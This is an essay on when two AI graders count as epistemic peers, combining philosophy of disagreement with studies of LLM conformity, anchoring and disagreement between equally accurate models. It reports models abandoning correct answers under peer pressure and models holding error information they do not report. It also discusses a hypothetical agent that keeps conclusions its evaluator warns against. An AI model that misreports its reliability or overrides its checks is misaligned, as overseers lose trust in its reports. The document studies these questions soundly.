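Real graders differ in leniency. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) gave three language models, Llama, Olmo and Qwen, identical prompts for labelling medical answers. For two of the three labels, Llama marked nearly every answer as meeting the criteria, while Olmo and Qwen were generally stricter. Cohen's kappa between the models averaged only 0.118. This shows that graders given the same instructions can apply different standards, though these figures don't measure how accurate the models were.

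### Equally accurate models that disagree

Machine-learning researchers have studied a more general form of this problem. *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* (2026) traces it to Leo Breiman, who in 2001 used "Rashomon effect" to describe how many different models can explain the same data about equally well. In 2020, Marx and colleagues introduced "predictive multiplicity" for cases in which such models make conflicting predictions about the same item.

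Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, studied how often similarly accurate models disagree when classifying medical images. For each combination of dataset and model design, they trained fifty models that differed only in the random starting values of their last layer. In almost every combination, they found no statistically detectable difference in the models' accuracy. Yet the share of images on which the fifty models did not all agree ranged from 1.2% for one design on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasounds.

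The 50% figure doesn't mean that any two of the models disagreed about half the images. The ultrasound test set had only 156 images, too few for the method to distinguish an error rate of 7.1% from anything below about 17.9%, so some of the supposedly equal models may have been worse than others. Still, the predictions for some patients depended on the random numbers used to start training.

Language models show the same pattern. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) compared models' answers to the 12,032 multiple-choice questions in MMLU-Pro. Models with similar accuracy disagreed on 16% to 66% of the questions. Among models that scored above 60%, the range was 16% to 38%. A model in that group could still get nearly 40% of the questions wrong, so frequent disagreement was possible. The possible disagreement shrinks as accuracy rises. Two pass-or-fail graders that are each right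 95% of the time can disagree on at most 10% of outputs.

Whether such differences matter depends on what the verdicts are for. Yang and Wang simulated a study of a new drug in which AI annotators read patients' notes to find out who had suffered a side effect. Two were almost equally accurate, at 93.6% and 93.8%, but one missed more side effects among patients who took the drug, and the other missed more among patients who didn't. The drug's true effect in the simulation was 1.0. The study would have estimated it at 0.37 using the first annotator and at 1.43 using the second. An annotator that was only 85% accurate but made its mistakes at random led to an estimate of 0.62, closer to the truth than either.

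They also had eight language models score real pupils' essays under a rubric, to see how much a reading programme had improved the pupils' writing. The estimated effect ranged from 0.19 to 0.35 depending on the model, compared with 0.44 using the original human scores. The model whose scores correlated best with the human ones didn't produce the estimate closest to 0.44.

Equally accurate graders could in principle disagree on every draft, though real graders are unlikely to differ that much. If ten graders were each wrong about a different tenth of the drafts, they would all be 90% accurate, but no draft would receive a unanimous verdict. *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2023) proves a similar result for models that also satisfy a standard of fairness between groups.

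### How finely should one divide the class?

The paracetamol draft belongs to many narrower classes on which we could compare A and B, including drafts about headaches, drafts that recommend a medicine, drafts that leave something out, and perhaps short drafts. A and B might be equally accurate on some of these classes and not on others.

This is an instance of the reference-class problem. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) quotes Hans Reichenbach's 1949 statement of it: "An individual thing or event may be incorporated in many reference classes". Each class may give a different probability. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, illustrate the problem with the chance that a woman called Alice will die within a year. An insurer could estimate this from women of her age with high blood pressure, or from those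 who also share her weight, job and vaccinations. If the insurer uses everything it knows about her, too few similar people will be left to learn from.

For graders, the narrowest class is a single draft. If A and B disagree about it and there is one correct verdict, only one of them is right, so graders who disagree would never be peers. Two graders can therefore be equally likely to be right only relative to limited information about the draft. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* goes further and denies that the reference-class problem is real, because it treats probabilities as something we construct with models rather than as facts about individual events. Even if that is correct, whoever runs the service still has to choose a class.

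When the verdicts arrive, she will know a draft's topic, its length and which grader passed it, so she can narrow the choice to these features. She can't divide drafts into good and bad, although that would separate A from B very clearly, because she doesn't yet know which drafts are bad. It makes sense to divide the class by a feature she knows if the graders' relative reliability varies with it and she has enough marked drafts on each side to tell. If A and B have only ever disagreed about four drafts on headaches, B's being right about three of them is weak evidence.

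Roth and colleagues propose using disagreements to find the divisions that matter. They consider two models that forecast probabilities, such as the chance of rain. If the models differ substantially on many cases, one can find a large group of cases for which their average predictions clearly differ. The actual average for that group will show that at least one model is wrong, and one can then correct that model and repeat the process. Each correction reduces the model's squared error, so the process soon ends with two models that agree about almost everything. Roth and colleagues conclude that if two equally accurate models disagree substantially, at least one of them can be improved.

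The example with 2,000 drafts shows how the idea could help, although pass-or-fail verdicts aren't probability forecasts. Whichever grader failed it, a disputed draft was more often bad than good. If she rejected every draft that either grader failed, she would be right about 252 of the 360 disputed drafts and 1,872 of all 2,000, or 93.6%. That is better than either grader alone, even though each was right in exactly half of their disagreements.

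Roth and colleagues acknowledge that corrected models can agree and still be wrong. They suggest spending more time and human expertise on any cases on which the models still differ, which is practical if there are few.

### Does it matter why a grader is right?

One objection to the likelihood account is that a track record doesn't show why a grader is right. For instance, it seems odd to call a grader that recognises dangerous advice the peer of one that judges drafts only by their length, even if both are right equally often.

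Part of the answer is that the likelihood account defines peers by their chances of being right, not by their track records, which are only evidence of those chances. Traits are evidence too. Cosker-Rowland points out that we often have to consider someone's evidence and reasoning skill to judge how likely she is to be right, so we may talk as if we accepted the virtues account. So if the service started writing longer drafts, the likelihood account could treat the two graders as unequal on the new drafts, even though they were peers on the old ones.

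The objection is harder to answer when the class isn't about to change. Suppose 900 of 1,000 drafts are good, and a grader called C passes every draft. C is 90% accurate. If A passes 90% of good drafts and fails 90% of bad ones, it is also 90% accurate. They disagree only when A fails a draft, which happens with 90 good drafts and 90 bad ones, so each is right in half of the disagreements. C passed the draft in every disagreement, so dividing the disagreements by who passed the draft doesn't distinguish the two graders. A and C are therefore peers by Elga's definition, even though C's verdicts don't depend on what the drafts contain.

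This result is strange, but it gives the right level of confidence. When A fails a draft and C passes it, the chance that the draft is bad is 50%, because good drafts outnumber bad ones by so much that A fails as many good drafts as bad ones. The likelihood account goes wrong only if we expect it to measure how much a grader contributes. A's verdicts help separate good drafts from bad ones, but C's add nothing because C would pass the draft whether it was good or bad.

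## Does responding alike to each other's verdicts make two evaluators peers?

The virtues and likelihood accounts both involve assessing each evaluator separately and then comparing the results. On the dispositionalist account, two evaluators are instead peers if they are disposed to respond in matching ways to each other's verdicts. A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way across a range of situations. A doctor who tends to reconsider when colleagues contradict her has such a disposition even on days when nobody contradicts her.

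The dispositionalist account is a reconstruction, not any particular philosopher's position. On this account, friends in a trivial dispute are peers because each is ready to give ground to the other. Philosophers usually explain things in the opposite order. Simpson, for example, considers the suggestion that the friends are right to give ground because they are peers.

In *What is (Dis)Agreement?*, which contains the closest published proposal, Rowbottom points out that people may disagree only because they have seen different evidence. For example, Alex is cautious about whether physicists have detected the Higgs boson, while Belinda is confident because she has just taken part in an experiment that found it. When Belinda shares the results, Alex comes to agree, and Belinda says Alex was right to be cautious before. Rowbottom suggests making the idea of a peer more precise by asking how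 far two people would agree across all the bodies of evidence they might share.

His proposal concerns responses to evidence in general, not to another person's verdicts. The difference matters for graders A and B, who see the same question, draft and rubric. If peers had to agree whenever they shared their evidence, every disagreement between A and B would count against their being peers. The dispositionalist account avoids this because it compares what they do after they disagree.

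### How graders respond and how they should

The account can be descriptive, about how evaluators actually respond to each other, or normative, about how they would respond if they were rational. *A Many-on-Many Model of Religious Peerhood* (2021) similarly distinguishes whether two people consider each other peers from whether they should. Two people might dismiss each other even though reason requires them to treat each other as peers.

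The simplest way to apply the descriptive version to graders is to compare their switching rates, meaning how often each grader changes its verdict after seeing a conflicting one. Suppose A and B disagree about 200 drafts, and each judges the drafts again after seeing the other's verdicts. If A changes 50 verdicts and B changes 52, their rates are 25% and 26%, which are nearly equal. One could also count changes from fit to unfit separately from changes in the other direction, since a grader might make one kind of change much more readily.

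Degrees of confidence need a slightly different measure. *Change My View?* (2026) describes the DeGroot model, in which each person revises her opinion by taking a weighted average of her neighbours' opinions. The weights describe how she is disposed to respond. Suppose two people start 80% and 20% confident in a claim, and each gives her own opinion a weight of 90% and the other's 10%. After one exchange, they are at 74% and 26%. If they keep exchanging opinions, both approach 50%.

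They would approach the same value with any other equal weights, as long as each person gives some weight to both opinions. If the second person gave the first a weight of 30%, while the first still gave her 10%, they would approach 65%. Matching weights therefore give two people equal influence over the value they approach, as the equal-weight view recommends for peers, but people can have equal influence without deserving it.

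The account does have some advantages. Peerhood is a relation between two evaluators, and switching rates can reflect this, because A might often switch to B's verdict but rarely to another grader's. The rates can also vary by task, so A and B might switch equally often on drafts about drug doses but not on drafts about when to see a doctor.

The main practical advantage of measuring switching rates is that nobody has to know which verdicts are correct. One needs only the graders and some drafts on which they disagree. Measuring a grader's accuracy requires gold labels, which are verdicts treated as correct for the measurement, and clinicians who could supply them are scarce.

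But graders can match in uninteresting ways. Two graders that never change their verdicts match perfectly, and so do two that always change them. The second pair would swap verdicts whenever they disagreed.

### Gelfert's complaint

Gelfert (2011) objects in *Who is an epistemic peer?* that definitions of peerhood tend to assume something about the correct response to disagreement. The normative version of the dispositionalist account does this explicitly, since it defines peers by how they would respond if they were rational.

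This is a problem because philosophers disagree about which response is rational. Suppose A and B are equally reliable and A has read the disputed draft correctly. On Kelly's 2005 view, A may keep its verdict and B ought to change. Since rationality would require different responses from them, the normative version implies that they aren't peers. On the equal-weight view, both should move equally far, so they are peers. Each side would then win, by definition, the argument about how peers should respond to each other.

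The normative version is also circular if we combine it with the equal-weight view. On that view, how far A should move depends on how likely B is to be right compared with A. We would therefore need to know whether they were peers before we could work out the responses we meant to use to establish peerhood.

Gelfert proposes that peers should have comparable reflective awareness of the character and limits of their knowledge. This criterion doesn't presuppose any view about how to respond to disagreement, but such awareness is relevant to how one should respond. For example, a grader that knows it often misses omissions has a good reason to reconsider when another grader reports one.

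Comparable awareness of their limits isn't enough to make two evaluators peers, however. Two graders could be equally aware of their limits, each flagging half of its own mistakes as doubtful, but if one were right about 95% of drafts and the other about 70%, the first would still be the better judge.

People may also be poor at assessing themselves and each other. Betts (2023), in *Epistemic Peers, Disagreement, and Biased Judgment*, argues that good judges of peerhood are hard to find. A related problem is that AI models may contain information about their own errors that they don't report. Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, cites a 2025 experiment by Hadas Orgad and colleagues, who trained a simple classifier to detect a model's wrong answers from its internal states. On one set of questions, the classifier scored 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.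 The model scored 0.74 when asked whether its own answers were true. A grader's statements about its own limits may therefore be less informative than its internal states.

### When deference makes unequal graders look equal

The descriptive version avoids Gelfert's complaint because it includes no claim about how graders should respond. But it has a more serious problem.

Suppose A and B disagree about 100 drafts, and A is right about 80 of them and B about 20. Each then sees the other's verdict and changes its own half the time, whether or not it was right. They switch equally often, so the descriptive version counts them as peers, even though A was four times as likely as B to be right.

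After the exchange, A keeps 40 of its 80 correct verdicts and gains 10 on the other 20 drafts, so it is now right about 50. B keeps 10 of its 20 correct verdicts and gains 40, so it is also right about 50. Someone who measured their accuracy only at this point would conclude that they were equally reliable. But the exchange itself made them equal, by lowering A's total by 30 and raising B's by 30.

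The final scores are equal only because the graders switch half the time. If each switched 10% of the time, A would end up right on about 74 drafts and B on about 26. If each always switched, they would swap scores. Their dispositions match in each case, so a match doesn't show that they were equally reliable to begin with.

The same can happen with people. A consultant and a medical student might be so polite that each gives way half the time. We could learn something about their manners from this, but not whose diagnosis to trust.

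The likelihood account handles the example correctly if we apply it to the verdicts A and B gave before the exchange. Anyone who wants to know how reliable two graders are should therefore record their verdicts before either sees the other's.

### Counting only responses that track the truth

One way to repair the account is to count only dispositions that track the truth, meaning that a grader switches more often when wrong than when right. This excludes the graders that switched half the time whether they were right or wrong.

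Suppose instead that both graders switch on 60% of the drafts they got wrong and 20% of those they got right. Of the same 100 drafts, A keeps 64 of its 80 correct verdicts and corrects 12 of its 20 mistakes, so it ends up right on 76. B keeps 16 of its 20 correct verdicts and corrects 48 of its 80 mistakes, so it ends up right on 64. The table compares this with the original example and with two graders who are much better at telling when they are wrong.

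| Switches when wrong | Switches when right | A right afterwards | B right afterwards | Verdicts A changes | Verdicts B changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 60% | 20% | 76 | 64 | 28 | 52 |
| 90% | 10% | 90 | 90 | 26 | 74 |

The repair doesn't exclude unequal graders. In the 60% and 20% case, A and B have matching dispositions that track the truth, although A's original verdicts were much better than B's.

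It also gives up the account's main practical advantage, because checking whether a grader switches more often when it is wrong requires gold labels. Anyone who has gold labels for the disputed drafts can just count how often each grader was right.

Overall switching rates can still show whether two graders are equally likely to be right, given a further assumption. In the 60% and 20% case, A changes 28 verdicts and B changes 52, because B is wrong more often and both graders tend to switch when they are wrong. If we knew that two graders tracked the truth equally well in this sense, equal switching rates would show that they were equally likely to be right. But we can't learn from the switching rates alone whether they do, since a grader might change few verdicts because it is usually right or because it rarely switches even when it is wrong.

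### Is it a good disposition to have?

The 60% and 20% case has another problem. A is three times as likely to switch when it is wrong as when it is right, but the exchange still reduces its correct verdicts from 80 to 76. Because A started with 80 correct verdicts and only 20 wrong ones, switching corrected 12 verdicts but spoiled 16.

As Agolli explains it, the philosopher Maria Lasonen-Aarnio evaluates a disposition by how often it leads to success, such as a true belief, compared with the other dispositions the person could have had. By this test, both A's and B's dispositions are poor, because A would be right about 80 drafts if it never switched, and B would be right about 80 if it always switched. To gain from switching selectively, A must be more than four times as likely to switch when it is wrong as when it is right, since it started with four correct verdicts for every mistake.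 The graders in the last row of the table pass Lasonen-Aarnio's test easily, because both end up right about 90 drafts, more than either could get by always switching or never switching.

Lasonen-Aarnio doubts that people can normally give up a belief only when a warning about their reasoning is accurate, because they would have to be sensitive to a mistake they had failed to notice. She compares them to climbers, who can make a habit of checking all their equipment twice but can't check twice only when they have overlooked something. Since credible warnings are usually right, she thinks the better disposition is to give up one's belief in response to them.

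Agolli argues that AI agents could be different. The argument concerns epistemic akrasia, which is believing something while judging that the belief is unjustified. Suppose an AI agent uses sound reasoning to find a security flaw in some software. An evaluator with an excellent record warns it that investigations like this one are usually defective, but doesn't identify any error. The agent accepts that its conclusion is unjustified, yet continues to believe it. This looks like a fault that a developer should correct by making the agent give up the belief.

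To show why that could be a mistake, Agolli imagines an agent that receives such warnings about 1,000 of its conclusions. Of these warnings, 900 are accurate. The agent gains a point for keeping a well-founded conclusion, loses a point for keeping an ill-founded one, and scores nothing for giving a conclusion up. If it can't tell which warnings are accurate, it should give up all 1,000 conclusions and score zero, because keeping them all would score −800.

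Suppose the agent has an internal signal, such as its confidence, that is present for 95 of the 100 well-founded conclusions and only 45 of the 900 ill-founded ones. If the agent keeps a conclusion only when the signal is present, it scores 95 − 45 = 50. Ill-founded conclusions outnumber well-founded ones by nine to one, so the score is positive only if the signal is more than nine times as likely to be present for a well-founded conclusion as for an ill-founded one. Here it is 19 times as likely. For the same reason, A had to be more than four times as likely to switch when it was wrong as when it was right.

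Agolli then supposes that the part of the agent that assesses its conclusions can't use this signal and relies on other clues. This self-assessment is right about 920 of the 1,000 conclusions. But it rejects 101 of the 140 conclusions that the agent keeps, and most of those rejections are wrong, since 57 of the 101 are well founded. If the agent had to follow its self-assessment, its score would fall from 50 to 37.

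Agolli doesn't recommend ignoring the self-assessment. Of the conclusions the agent kept, 44 of the 101 that failed the self-assessment were ill founded, compared with one of the 39 that passed. If checking is easy enough, it makes sense to check the ones that failed before reporting them. Similarly, when B disagrees, A might do best to keep its verdict while the person who runs the service still asks a clinician to look at the draft.

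The example shows only that such an agent is possible. Agolli acknowledges that no experiment has established that a current model has this combination of abilities. Some evidence supports parts of it, including a finding that a model's confidence in an answer predicts whether it will change the answer when contradicted. Agolli also notes that the experiments measured whether answers were correct, not whether the reasoning was sound. This limitation matters less for graders, since the service mainly needs correct verdicts. Orgad and colleagues' classifiers worked poorly when moved from one dataset to another. This is a bigger concern, because a signal that helps on one class of outputs may not help on the next.

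### Does the repaired account differ from the likelihood account?

Suppose two graders are peers if the same disposition would be best for both. Whether this definition differs from the likelihood account depends on how well the graders can tell when they are wrong.

If they can't tell at all, the account gives the same results as the likelihood account for pass-or-fail verdicts. The grader that is right more often when they disagree should never switch, and the other should always switch. The same disposition can be best for both only if each is right in half of their disagreements, and then switching doesn't change how many correct verdicts either can expect.

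The two accounts conflict when the graders can tell very well which verdict is right. In the last row of the table, A and B both do best by switching selectively, even though A was right about 80 drafts before the exchange and B about only 20. They would be peers under the repaired account, but under the likelihood account they would not have been peers when they gave their original verdicts.

However, the likelihood account can also explain what these graders have in common. Once each has seen the other's verdict, each is 90% likely to be right. They differ in how well they judge drafts alone, but they are equally good at recognising the correct verdict when another grader suggests it. This could happen if B rarely noticed a missing warning by itself but could easily confirm one that A had pointed out. The person who runs the service should care about both abilities, but she can describe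 each as a chance of being right, so she doesn't need a separate definition of peerhood.

*Peer-Hood* (2011) argues that one can rationally regard a disputant as a peer without any background information about her, and that this is the better policy unless one makes implausible assumptions about how effectively reconsidering leads to the truth. With graders, one can measure this effectiveness instead of assuming it. Given gold labels for some disputed drafts, one can count how often a grader replaces a wrong verdict with a right one and how often it does the reverse.

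### Do peers owe each other answers?

Switching rates don't show whether evaluators reply to each other's disagreement, which people often expect of their peers. If a colleague says you are wrong, you normally owe her a reply, even if you don't change your mind. One might therefore take responding alike to mean that the evaluators owe each other replies, rather than that they give way equally often.

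In *Disagreement and alienation*, Marušić and White (2023) defend an obligation of this kind. They argue that people trying to answer a question together are answerable to each other, and that this prevents them from treating each other's conflicting judgements as evidence about the question.

Marušić and White start with how people relate to their own judgements. When you work out your share of a restaurant bill, you normally just accept the result. You don't think, "I believe the share is $43, and I'm usually right about such things, so it is probably $43." You couldn't always reason this way, because at some point you have to draw a conclusion from the evidence itself. But Marušić and White think the equal-weight view requires you to take this detached attitude once a peer disagrees, treating your own conviction as a psychological fact, like an instrument reading. They call this being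 alienated from your own judgement.

A defender of the equal-weight view might reply that the situation calls for some detachment. The philosopher Earl Conee imagines that equally able experts disagree about a claim, X, and that you know nothing else about it. You have no more reason to accept X than to reject it. Then you learn that you are one of the experts who accept it. Conee thinks this gives you no more reason to accept X, since an opinion isn't more likely to be true because it's yours.

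Marušić and White respond that it depends on how you find out that you are one of the experts. If you learned that X is a claim about free will that you have worked on for years, you would remember the arguments that convinced you, and you could reasonably think that they favoured X. If you learned only that you were one of the experts, without learning what X was, you would have no arguments to consider. Real disagreements are rarely like this second case, so Marušić and White deny that Conee's example shows how to respond to them.

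On their own view, what you ought to believe in a shared inquiry depends only on the original evidence. But you can't simply dismiss the other person, because you have reasons to engage with her that don't depend on treating her opinion as evidence.

In 2013, the philosopher Fabienne Peter had drawn a different conclusion from a similar idea. She argued that peers are accountable to each other, and that this helps explain why they should move towards each other's opinions. She relies on Stephen Darwall's distinction between advice and demands. If a doctor advises you to stop smoking, your reason to stop comes from the medical facts. If someone tells you to get off her foot, she is making a demand she has the authority to make. Peter thinks that a peer's disagreement is more like the demand.

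In *Conciliation without Command*, Chaturvedi and Kashyap reply to Peter that one can explain, without appealing to demands, why peers should conciliate. They treat a peer's disagreement as higher-order evidence and compare it to learning that you have taken a drug that impairs your reasoning. You should become less confident, though nobody has demanded it. Their explanation also covers absent peers. For example, a doctor may have reason to reconsider a diagnosis after reading a contrary note by a colleague who has since died, even though the two can no longer hold each other to account.

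This is a good objection to Peter, but it has less force against Marušić and White. They don't use answerability to explain why peers should conciliate, and their claim about it applies only to people who are inquiring together, so it doesn't cover an absent colleague. Chaturvedi and Kashyap also accept that peers who deliberate together could have obligations about how they do so, and deny only that we need such obligations to explain why peers should conciliate.

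The comparison with evidence is more useful for the person who runs the service. She isn't a party to the dispute, so she can treat A's and B's verdicts as evidence without being alienated from any judgement of her own. And if A and B return their verdicts separately, they aren't engaged in a shared inquiry.

She could still ask them to respond to each other's objections. For example, she could tell A B's objection that the paracetamol draft lacks a warning about cold remedies, as well as B's verdict that the draft is unfit. A could then check the draft for the warning and consider whether the rubric requires it. If A changes its verdict only when it can confirm the fault, it should switch more often when it was wrong than when it was right. That would not hold if A accepted any objection that sounded plausible.

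## How do AI models respond when they see another model's verdict?

The switching rates in the examples about A and B were invented, but researchers have measured real ones. We can use the measured rates to see what the dispositionalist account, on which peers respond in matching ways to each other's verdicts, would imply for actual models.

In most of the experiments, models answer questions rather than grade work. A model answers alone, sees the answers other participants supposedly gave, and answers again. The other participants are usually scripted, so the researchers control what they say and whether they are right. A grader judges someone else's work under a rubric, so it may change its verdict less often than these models change their own answers.

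### When a grader sees an earlier score

In one experiment that did use graders, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026, *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*) had eight language models score 20 texts from 0 to 5, and counted 4 or more as acceptance. In one condition, the grader saw only the task, the text and the rubric. In another, the prompt also described the text as a revision and gave an earlier score for it, without identifying the score's source. The researchers had picked this score at random from below 4, so it contained no information about the text.

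Seven of the eight graders gave lower scores on average when the prompt included an earlier score. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average fell the most, by 0.71 points, and its acceptance rate fell by 22 percentage points. GPT-4.1's average fell by 0.41 points, while Llama-3.1-8B's hardly changed. For one combination of model and task, Kapetanovic and colleagues also asked the grader to reason step by step and warned it to disregard the earlier score, but neither reduced the shift.

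Two of the graders, Llama-3.2-3B and DeepSeek-R1, lowered their average scores by almost the same amount (0.25 and 0.27 points), although DeepSeek-R1 is a far larger model. We can't tell from this whether they are equally good graders, because the 20 texts had no correct scores to compare theirs with.

In a separate test on industry data labelled by people, showing the graders a wrong label changed about 10% of their correct judgements to that label. So if B sees A's verdict before giving its own, some of B's agreement with A may be copying.

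### How much of the response depends on a peer?

A prompt that shows a model six peers giving the same wrong answer contains both disagreement from other participants and six repetitions of an answer. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (Hu and Qu, 2026) separates the two. It tested six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on seven sets of questions. The models had 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Each model answered a question, then answered it again with six added lines in the prompt that all asserted the same wrong option. In the control condition, the lines named no speaker and only stated the option, as in "The answer is B".

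The models abandoned 66.5% of their correct answers when the lines in the prompt had no speaker. They abandoned 57.4% when the same lines came from "Person 1", "Person 2" and so on, 79.4% when the lines came from a panel of experts, and 10.3% when the prompt only asked them to double-check. Most of the apparent deference to peers therefore occurred even when the lines weren't attributed to anyone, and attributing them to unnamed people lowered the rate by 9.1 percentage points.

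The models' responses depended partly on what the six lines said. When the lines asserted an option that didn't exist, the models abandoned only 15.2% of their correct answers. But their responses were also unstable. When all six lines repeated the correct answer that a model had just given, again with no speaker, the models still abandoned that answer 25.7% of the time, which persuasion can't explain.

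The rate at which a grader switches its verdict after seeing another model's combines its response to a peer, its response to a repeated claim and its own inconsistency. If graders A and B both switch on 25% of disputed drafts, they may be equally suggestible without responding to each other as peers. Isolating A's response to B would require showing A the same contrary verdict with no source and measuring how much naming B changes the rate. This would show how much weight A gives B's name, but not whether B deserves that weight.

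### Do models yield more to their own kind?

The source of a verdict matters somewhat. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, tested twelve open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on nine sets of multiple-choice questions. Each model saw seven scripted participants choose the same wrong option, only on questions it had answered correctly on its own. When the participants had no labels, the models adopted the wrong option in 13.3% of trials.

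Labels changed this rate:

- **Arbitrary groups.** Models in "Group Blue" adopted the wrong answer in 16.4% of trials when it came from Group Blue and 4.2% when it came from Group Green.
- **AI and humans.** The rate was 17.4% when the participants were AI assistants and 11.8% when they were human.
- **Model families.** The rate was 16.4% when the participants belonged to the model's own family, such as Llama, and 6.9% when they were GPT models.

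The rise for a model's own family was not statistically significant, though ten of the twelve models moved in that direction. The fall for GPT models was significant. So there is better evidence that models discount other families than that they favour their own. (This differs from graders' preference for outputs they wrote themselves, since these labels describe who gave an answer that the model is comparing with its own.)

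The discount doesn't seem to reflect a view about which models are reliable, because it was largest for the groups named after colours. If A and B came from different families and were told so in their prompts, they might discount each other equally. Their dispositions would then match only because of a label unrelated to how well either grades.

Larger models were better at answering the questions, but size didn't significantly predict how often a model yielded to a unanimous majority. Size mattered more once some of the seven participants gave the right answer. Soffer and colleagues call these participants allies. The table shows how often models adopted the majority's wrong answer as the number of allies rose.

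| Model size (parameters) | No allies | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 billion | 27.8% | 29.2% | 25.2% | 15.2% | 3.5% |
| 7 to 14 billion | 10.4% | 13.5% | 11.5% | 6.0% | 2.9% |
| 27 billion or more | 7.1% | 6.0% | 4.3% | 1.3% | 0.3% |

In the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, a single ally cut the rate at which people yielded to the group from about 32% to 5.5%. The large models yielded a little less with each added ally. The smaller ones changed little until the allies were close to outnumbering the others, as if they were following the majority.

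Two models can respond similarly in one situation and differently in another. With no allies, the middle group yielded about one and a half times as often as the large models, but with three allies it yielded more than four times as often. *Conformity in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that models conform more as the number of participants who agree on an answer grows. According to *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026), four of six models tended to conform more when votes were public. Anyone who claims that two graders have matching dispositions would therefore have to specify how many other verdicts the graders see, whose verdicts those are, and who will see the graders' own.

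The model had already answered every question correctly, so the majority was always wrong. A model that never changes its answer would therefore score perfectly, even if it would also ignore a peer that was right.

### Resisting wrong peers and accepting right ones

Hussain and Nielbo (2026) tested both cases in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*. They used 23 open-weight models with 14 to 70 billion parameters and three question sets: MMLU (multiple-choice general knowledge), GPQA (harder science questions) and SimpleQA (factual questions without answer options). Each model first answered alone, then saw a group of peers unanimously give a different answer.

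Resistance is the share of its correct answers that a model keeps when its peers are wrong, and receptivity is the share of its wrong answers that it corrects when its peers are right. On MMLU, resistance averaged 74.9% and receptivity 59.6%. On SimpleQA, the figures were 17.8% and 94.3%, so the models usually adopted the group's answer whether or not it was right. The difference makes some sense, because a model can sometimes work out the answer to a multiple-choice question but has little way to check an isolated fact.

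These figures show how closely switching depends on whether the model was wrong. Suppose a model disagrees with a group 100 times, one side is right each time, and the model starts out right in half of the cases. On the MMLU figures, it would end up right about 67 times, because it keeps 74.9% of its correct answers and corrects 59.6% of its mistakes. On the SimpleQA figures, it would end up right about 56 times. The models switched answers far more often on SimpleQA but gained less accuracy from it.

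Several researchers have proposed prompts that make models conform less. Hussain and Nielbo tested four of these and two of their own. "Devil's Advocate", one of the existing four, adds a peer who gives a different wrong answer. Their own "Anchored Reconsideration" tells the model to decide on the merits and change its answer only for a reason it can name. Their other prompt has the model work through the question step by step before it commits to an answer. The table shows the changes on MMLU in percentage points. The last column is calculated from these changes for a model that is right in half of its disagreements.

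| Method | Resistance | Receptivity | Net change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's Advocate | +1.5 | −3.7 | −1.1 |
| Question Distillation | +5.1 | −5.8 | −0.4 |
| Empowered Persona | +4.5 | −9.5 | −2.5 |
| Reflection | +7.9 | −15.3 | −3.7 |
| Anchored Reconsideration | +4.9 | −10.7 | −2.9 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +2.6 | +2.2 | +2.4 |

The first five methods all increased resistance but reduced receptivity. When Hussain and Nielbo plotted resistance against receptivity, these methods and the original prompt fell close to a single downward-sloping line on each set of questions. They explain that the model can't tell a confident wrong peer from a confident right one, so a prompt that makes it trust its own answer more does so in both cases.

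The trade is worthwhile only if the model is right often enough when it disagrees. Based on the MMLU figures, Reflection increases the number of correct answers only if the model is right in more than about 66% of its disagreements. A model that is much better than its peers could benefit, but one whose peers are equally reliable would get fewer answers right. On SimpleQA, where models change their answers easily, Reflection would help slightly even between equally reliable models. Evaluators therefore need to know how reliable two graders are before deciding how firmly the graders should hold to their verdicts.

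Reasoning was a partial exception. Its gains across all of MMLU were small enough to be due to chance, but in subjects such as mathematics and physics, where a model can work out the answer, it raised resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6. It made no clear difference in subjects that mostly require recall. Hussain and Nielbo think reasoning helps when it gives the model evidence that doesn't come from its peers. They expect looking things up would help even more, though they haven't tested this. In the paracetamol case, A could look up what cold remedies contain instead of deciding how far to trust B.

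In the same study, more accurate models switched less often on MMLU when a peer was wrong, with a correlation of −0.64. That would account for about 40% of the variation between models, so similar switching rates are only weak evidence of similar accuracy. On SimpleQA the correlation was only −0.17. A model's switching rate on one kind of question was also a poor guide to its rate on another. Yi-1.5-34B-Chat switched least often of the 23 models on both multiple-choice sets, but it abandoned 63% of its correct answers on SimpleQA.

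### Yielding without being persuaded

A model that switches its answer may still represent whatever led to its first one. *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) studied this with two-step questions. For example, naming the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located requires first identifying the country as Spain. Four open-weight models answered such questions correctly on their own. Three scripted peers then gave a wrong answer, such as Rome, and each model answered again. The word "Spain" never appeared in the conversation.

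As the model began its second answer, Ni and Zou examined its internal activity with a tool called the Jacobian lens, which estimates which words the model is poised to produce. Their score is how often the missing step, here Spain, ranked among the top 100 words, minus how often an unrelated entity did. When the model had given in, the scores were 0.85 for Qwen3.5-4B, 0.24 for Gemma-4-E4B, 0.22 for Qwen3.6-27B and 0.03 for Llama-3.1-8B. Nearly all of these answers were to questions that weren't about capitals, such as which country someone was born in, where the missing step is the city of birth. So at least some of the time, three of the models still represented the step behind their first answer while stating the peers' answer.

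This doesn't show that they still believed their first answer. A low score doesn't show that a model had been persuaded either. Scores were also low when the researchers ordered the models to state a particular answer without giving them any reason to change their minds. There is some evidence that the original step could still affect the answer in the two Qwen models. Artificially strengthening it brought back the original answer in up to 41% of cases for one and 19% for the other. It had no such effect in Gemma or Llama.

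Ni and Zou also varied whether the model could see its own first answer when it answered again. The table shows how often each model gave in.

| Model | First answer visible | First answer hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% |

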